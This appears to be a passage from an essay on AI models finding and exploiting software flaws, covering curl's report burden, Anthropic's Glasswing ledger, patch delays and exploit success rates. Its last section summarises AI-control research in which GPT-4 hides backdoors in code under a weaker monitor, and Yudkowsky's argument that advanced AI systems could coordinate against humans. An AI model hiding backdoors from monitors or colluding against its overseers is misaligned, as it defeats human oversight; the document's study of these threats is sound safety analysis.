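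DeepBinary could supply the missing comparison with few changes. Researchers would give Sol one full attempt at each target and spend the same $4,318 on about 20 attempts by DeepSeek or a mixture of cheap models. They would use the same scaffold and tools for both, and count how many of the bugs found by Sol the cheap group also found, especially the serious ones. Each side would need several repetitions, because even two sets of attempts by Sol would not find the same bugs. Three repetitions of both sides would cost about $26,000, the same as the original comparison of seven models.

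## From finding a flaw to fixing it before it is used

Even if 20 attempts by a cheap model found every Windows bug that Sol found, defenders would still have most of their work to do. Someone has to check each report and send it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write a patch and get users to install it. An attacker only has to find one usable flaw and build an exploit for it, so attackers have an advantage even when both sides are equally good at finding flaws.

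A flaw in curl shows how long the defenders' steps can take. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. According to Stenberg, curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, but users could not get the patch until 14 October, 29 days after the report. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely because it depended on many details of the victim's system and most attempts would only have crashed curl.

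An attacker who found the flaw on the same day as Tong would have had those 29 days to use it, less the time needed to build an exploit. To prevent any attack, the defenders would have had to find the flaw weeks before the attacker did, and earlier still because users take time to install patches.

### What ten thousand reports cost to check

In an illustrative case, 1,000 weak auditors each file ten reports about a program, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check each report. Checking all 10,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. If one report in 30 describes a real flaw, as in clearbluejar's first scan of FreeBSD, about 333 are correct, and finding each one takes an average of 15 hours of review.

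Each distinct flaw takes more hours of checking if the auditors all use the same model, because they will report many of the same flaws. If the 333 correct reports describe only 20 different flaws, each flaw takes 250 hours of checking.

An automatic test can greatly reduce this work. Suppose every auditor has to supply an input that crashes the program, and a computer tries the input before anyone reads the report. The test might reject 99% of the false reports, but also a fifth of the correct ones, since not every flaw causes a crash. Reviewers then receive about 267 correct reports and 97 false ones, and can check them in about 180 hours instead of 5,000. But they never see the other 67 correct reports, which probably include most of the logic errors.

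Attackers who use weak auditors also have to deal with false positives, but they can stop at the first success, while defenders have to check every report. If one report in 30 describes a real flaw, an attacker needs about 15 hours of checking to find one, and that flaw may be useless for an attack.

A reproducible failure also doesn't prove that a flaw matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws with their maintainers' consent, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, each with a way to reproduce the reported flaw. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of them described real problems, but the maintainers judged only five of these to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and the other 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three more reports described behavior that was not a bug. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested patch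 would have created the vulnerability it described.

The share of correct reports was 91% by one standard and 11% by another. The maintainers could reasonably have decided that the scanner was not worth their time, and Stenberg wrote that they might reconsider taking part. But Tong had used the same scanner to find the serious flaw in September, so a project that ignores a source of mostly trivial reports may miss an important one.

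### Better reports and more work

Curl had already stopped paying for reports by then, having closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. During 2025 the bounty had attracted a growing number of worthless reports written with AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banning people who sent worthless reports did little good because they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only somewhat.

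Within three months the worthless reports had largely disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that people were still using AI but were sending much better reports. The end of the payments may have driven away the worst reporters, but the models had also improved, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The better reports did not reduce the work. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), by late May curl was receiving more than one a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. A maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense quickly, but for a plausible report Stenberg had to verify the problem, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and explain it publicly.

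Most of the plausible reports still did not describe vulnerabilities. In one week in April, Stenberg counted seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability. Expert searchers had a similar yield. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week of work on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. Stenberg wrote that the project was so far treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

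In July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports so they could rest. Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of no resulting harm, but said it was too early to be sure.

When the reports kept coming, curl changed its rules again. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and repair them. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a patched release exists, a risk Stenberg accepted because the flaws do little damage. In Raymond's arrangement a large crowd found the bugs and a small core dealt with the reports, but curl now has so many people finding flaws that it is trying to recruit a crowd to deal with the reports as well.

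### The repair record of 2026

Curl's difficulties are part of a wider pattern. Since April 2026 Anthropic has searched open-source software with Mythos and kept a public ledger of the results. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. In September VulnCheck had counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, so the ledger had grown by almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

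Comparing the 217 fixed flaws with the 37,966 findings makes maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. Poireault (2026) covered the same count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Another 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, so by that count maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's own figures and found it only partly justified. It also noted that the count leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly.

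Anthropic's own counts are more favourable. The table compares VulnCheck's figures with those in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (end of November 2026).

| Count | Flaws | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May (serious flaws only) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| VulnCheck, early November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
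| Anthropic, end of November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The last two counts are probably based on different definitions of a patched flaw, since maintainers are unlikely to have patched 412 flaws in three weeks after patching 15 in two months. Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some patches because maintainers do not always announce them. By either count, most of the flaws had no confirmed patch.

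Anthropic also could not review flaws as fast as its model, Mythos, found them. By May, its reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos had rated as serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

Organisations that employ people to repair their own code have moved much faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

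Better tools for finding bugs have not made Linux developers faster at repairing them. Bai and colleagues found that the median time from a kernel bug's first crash to its repair has stayed at roughly three weeks since 2019. Over the whole period, 13% of the bugs took more than a year. About half of the delay came before anyone posted a patch, although the typical repair changed only five lines in one file. This suggests developers spend more time getting to a bug and understanding it than typing the correction. More than a quarter of the repaired bugs came without a way to reproduce the crash, and at least 4% of the repairs corrected an earlier repair.

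The delay matters more because attackers use some of the flaws. According to VulnCheck figures published by the technology site Clubic, the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 CVEs by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%, which implies about twice as many exploited flaws. But in August, Open Source Security (2026), discussing VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, reported that the number of exploited flaws was not growing. Exploitation may have increased later in the year, or the two figures may count different things.

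VulnCheck had found signs of exploitation for two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. A rate of 1.4% would give about six. So far, there is little public evidence that attackers are using the flaws Mythos found. But an attack that uses a secret flaw can take years to detect, and many of these CVEs are only months old.

### Between the patch and the user

Some users do not install a patch promptly, even for a famous flaw. Durumeric and colleagues found that about 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable to Heartbleed two days after its disclosure, and about 3% almost two months later. Most site owners acted quickly, but attacks began within 24 hours of the disclosure. Obscure flaws do not get this publicity, and many devices have no owner who watches for updates.

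Some users want to install a patch and can't. In 2026 a large American power company found an old copy of curl's library on its Windows computers and asked the curl project to update it. Stenberg had to refuse because thousands of Windows programs include their own copy of the library, and only the maker of the program that had installed this one could safely replace it. A patch to a shared component doesn't protect all users until every software maker that includes the component has passed the patch on.

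Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look, since they can compare the old code with the new. To test how well Mythos could use such information, Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known and patched flaws in the Linux kernel, from which it selected 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded, giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled people have typically needed days or weeks for this work.

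Faster exploits strengthen Rescorla's 2004 objection to searching for flaws, that publication causes attacks on people who have not installed the patch. If attackers need a day instead of three weeks to write an exploit, many more users are still unprotected when the attacks start. Keeping the flaw secret is also riskier than it was in 2004, because somebody else may soon find it with an AI model.

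Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten the time it allows before disclosing serious flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes. The industry's usual limit is 90 days. A shorter limit puts pressure on slow companies, but it could expose the users of volunteer projects that are already behind on fixes.

### Why exploits favour the stronger model

The largest measured difference between a strong model and a weaker one is in building exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs from websites. Opus 4.6 built two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos built 181 and gained partial control in 29 further attempts.

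Both models started from the same flaws, so none of this difference comes from finding them. If the two had a similar number of attempts, Mythos was about 90 times as successful. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities using Mythos on one version of Firefox as it did using Opus 4.6 on an earlier version. Both ratios are rough. The size of the two searches is unknown, many of the 181 exploits may use the same flaws, and the test left out the sandbox that normally limits what a web page can do to the computer.

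The gap may be so wide because an exploit often requires several successful steps in a row. Suppose an exploit takes four steps, and a weak model completes each step 30% of the time and a strong model 90% of the time. The weak model completes all four 0.8% of the time and the strong one 66% of the time, so a threefold advantage at each step becomes an 81-fold advantage overall. Finding a flaw can also take several steps, as with the hard OpenBSD flaw, but many flaws take only one step to find.

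Repetition can help here too. At a 0.8% success rate per attempt, the weak model would need about 280 attempts for a 90% chance of a working exploit. Checking the attempts is easy because an exploit either works or does not, and an attacker can make them all in private on a copy of the software. Attackers, like defenders, can therefore use large numbers of cheap runs.

Attackers look for flaws in order to exploit them, but defenders can usually repair a flaw without attacking anything, so skill at building exploits is less useful to them. It does save them some time in deciding what to repair first. The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos found looked harmless at first, because a standard protection should have blocked the attack. By building an exploit, Mythos showed that the protection did not cover that part of the code.

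Defenders can also make exploits harder to build without finding more flaws. Mythos found many Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but the kernel's several layers of protection kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. It succeeded nearly a dozen times when it started with an ordinary user's account and combined two to four flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect protections that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly.

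### When defenders have the strongest model

Anthropic responded to the difference in exploit skill by controlling who could use Mythos. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered it to some open-source developers, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and the total was more than 10,000. In October Anthropic merged the project with another programme to form three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

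While the restrictions hold, the best-protected companies have a stronger model than most of their attackers, so defenders don't always have to pit many weak auditors against one strong attacker. These companies can use the stronger model on their most important code and cheap models on everything else.

Even if Microsoft can defend itself with strong models, a smaller project may have only weak ones to use against an attacker with a strong one. Stenberg, for example, signed a contract for access to Mythos and waited for weeks, but never got access.

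A head start also helps defenders only to the extent that they fix flaws before it ends. In May, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. If an attacker had obtained such a model at the end of November and found the same 5,087 open-source flaws, about 88% of those flaws would have had no confirmed patch.

Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may gain in the short term, but they expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but became a standard tool for defence. They also expect developers to use the models before releasing new code, so that many flaws never reach users. Curl already partly does this. Stenberg says that AI tools regularly point out problems in proposed changes, and that the code would be worse without them.

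The comparison with fuzzers leaves out turning crashes into exploits, the step at which Mythos improved most, since a fuzzer only finds the crashes. Checking new code also does nothing for old devices that nobody updates, and the defenders' models may miss flaws that the attackers' models find. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the optimistic view because it sells models to defenders. The prediction may still be right for companies that can check and update all their software quickly, but it is much less convincing for a power company with an old file that nobody can identify.

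### Many weaker AI systems against a stronger one

Writers on AI safety have discussed a broader version of this contest, in which the attacker is an AI system with harmful goals. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that such a system would not necessarily be able to take over a well-prepared world, because people could have put many capable AI systems to work on security before it appeared. The attacker might be more capable than any one of them, but it would have fewer resources than all of them together and less time to prepare.

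Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested a small version of this idea in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide a back door in them. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they assumed to be trustworthy, rated how suspicious each program looked, and people could inspect only a few of them. Combining the ratings with these inspections was considerably safer than simpler precautions. GPT-3.5 only had to help choose which programs people should inspect, so it did not need to program as well as GPT-4.

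In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected plans that set AI systems against each other, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems could coordinate among themselves and that humans could not take part in their agreements. If so, the defending crowd might not stay on the defenders' side. This objection applies mainly to systems much more capable than the small models that look for flaws today.

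A more immediate problem is that the weaker systems may all miss a stronger system's attack, just as the ten small models all missed some of AISLE's flaws.

Software has two features that favour large numbers of defenders. A computer can often check a suspected flaw easily, so the crowd can make many mistakes as long as one member is right. A patch also protects everyone who installs it, so one auditor's discovery can benefit millions of people. Defenders against many other attacks lack these advantages. For example, no automatic test can reliably detect whether a message is meant to manipulate an official, and warning one official does not protect others.

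Attackers have an advantage because one missed flaw can be enough. Defenders in the GPT-4 experiment were better placed than most software makers, because they received everything the stronger model wrote and could inspect it before using it. A software maker usually can't watch an attacker search, and has to fix flaws without knowing which one the attacker will choose.
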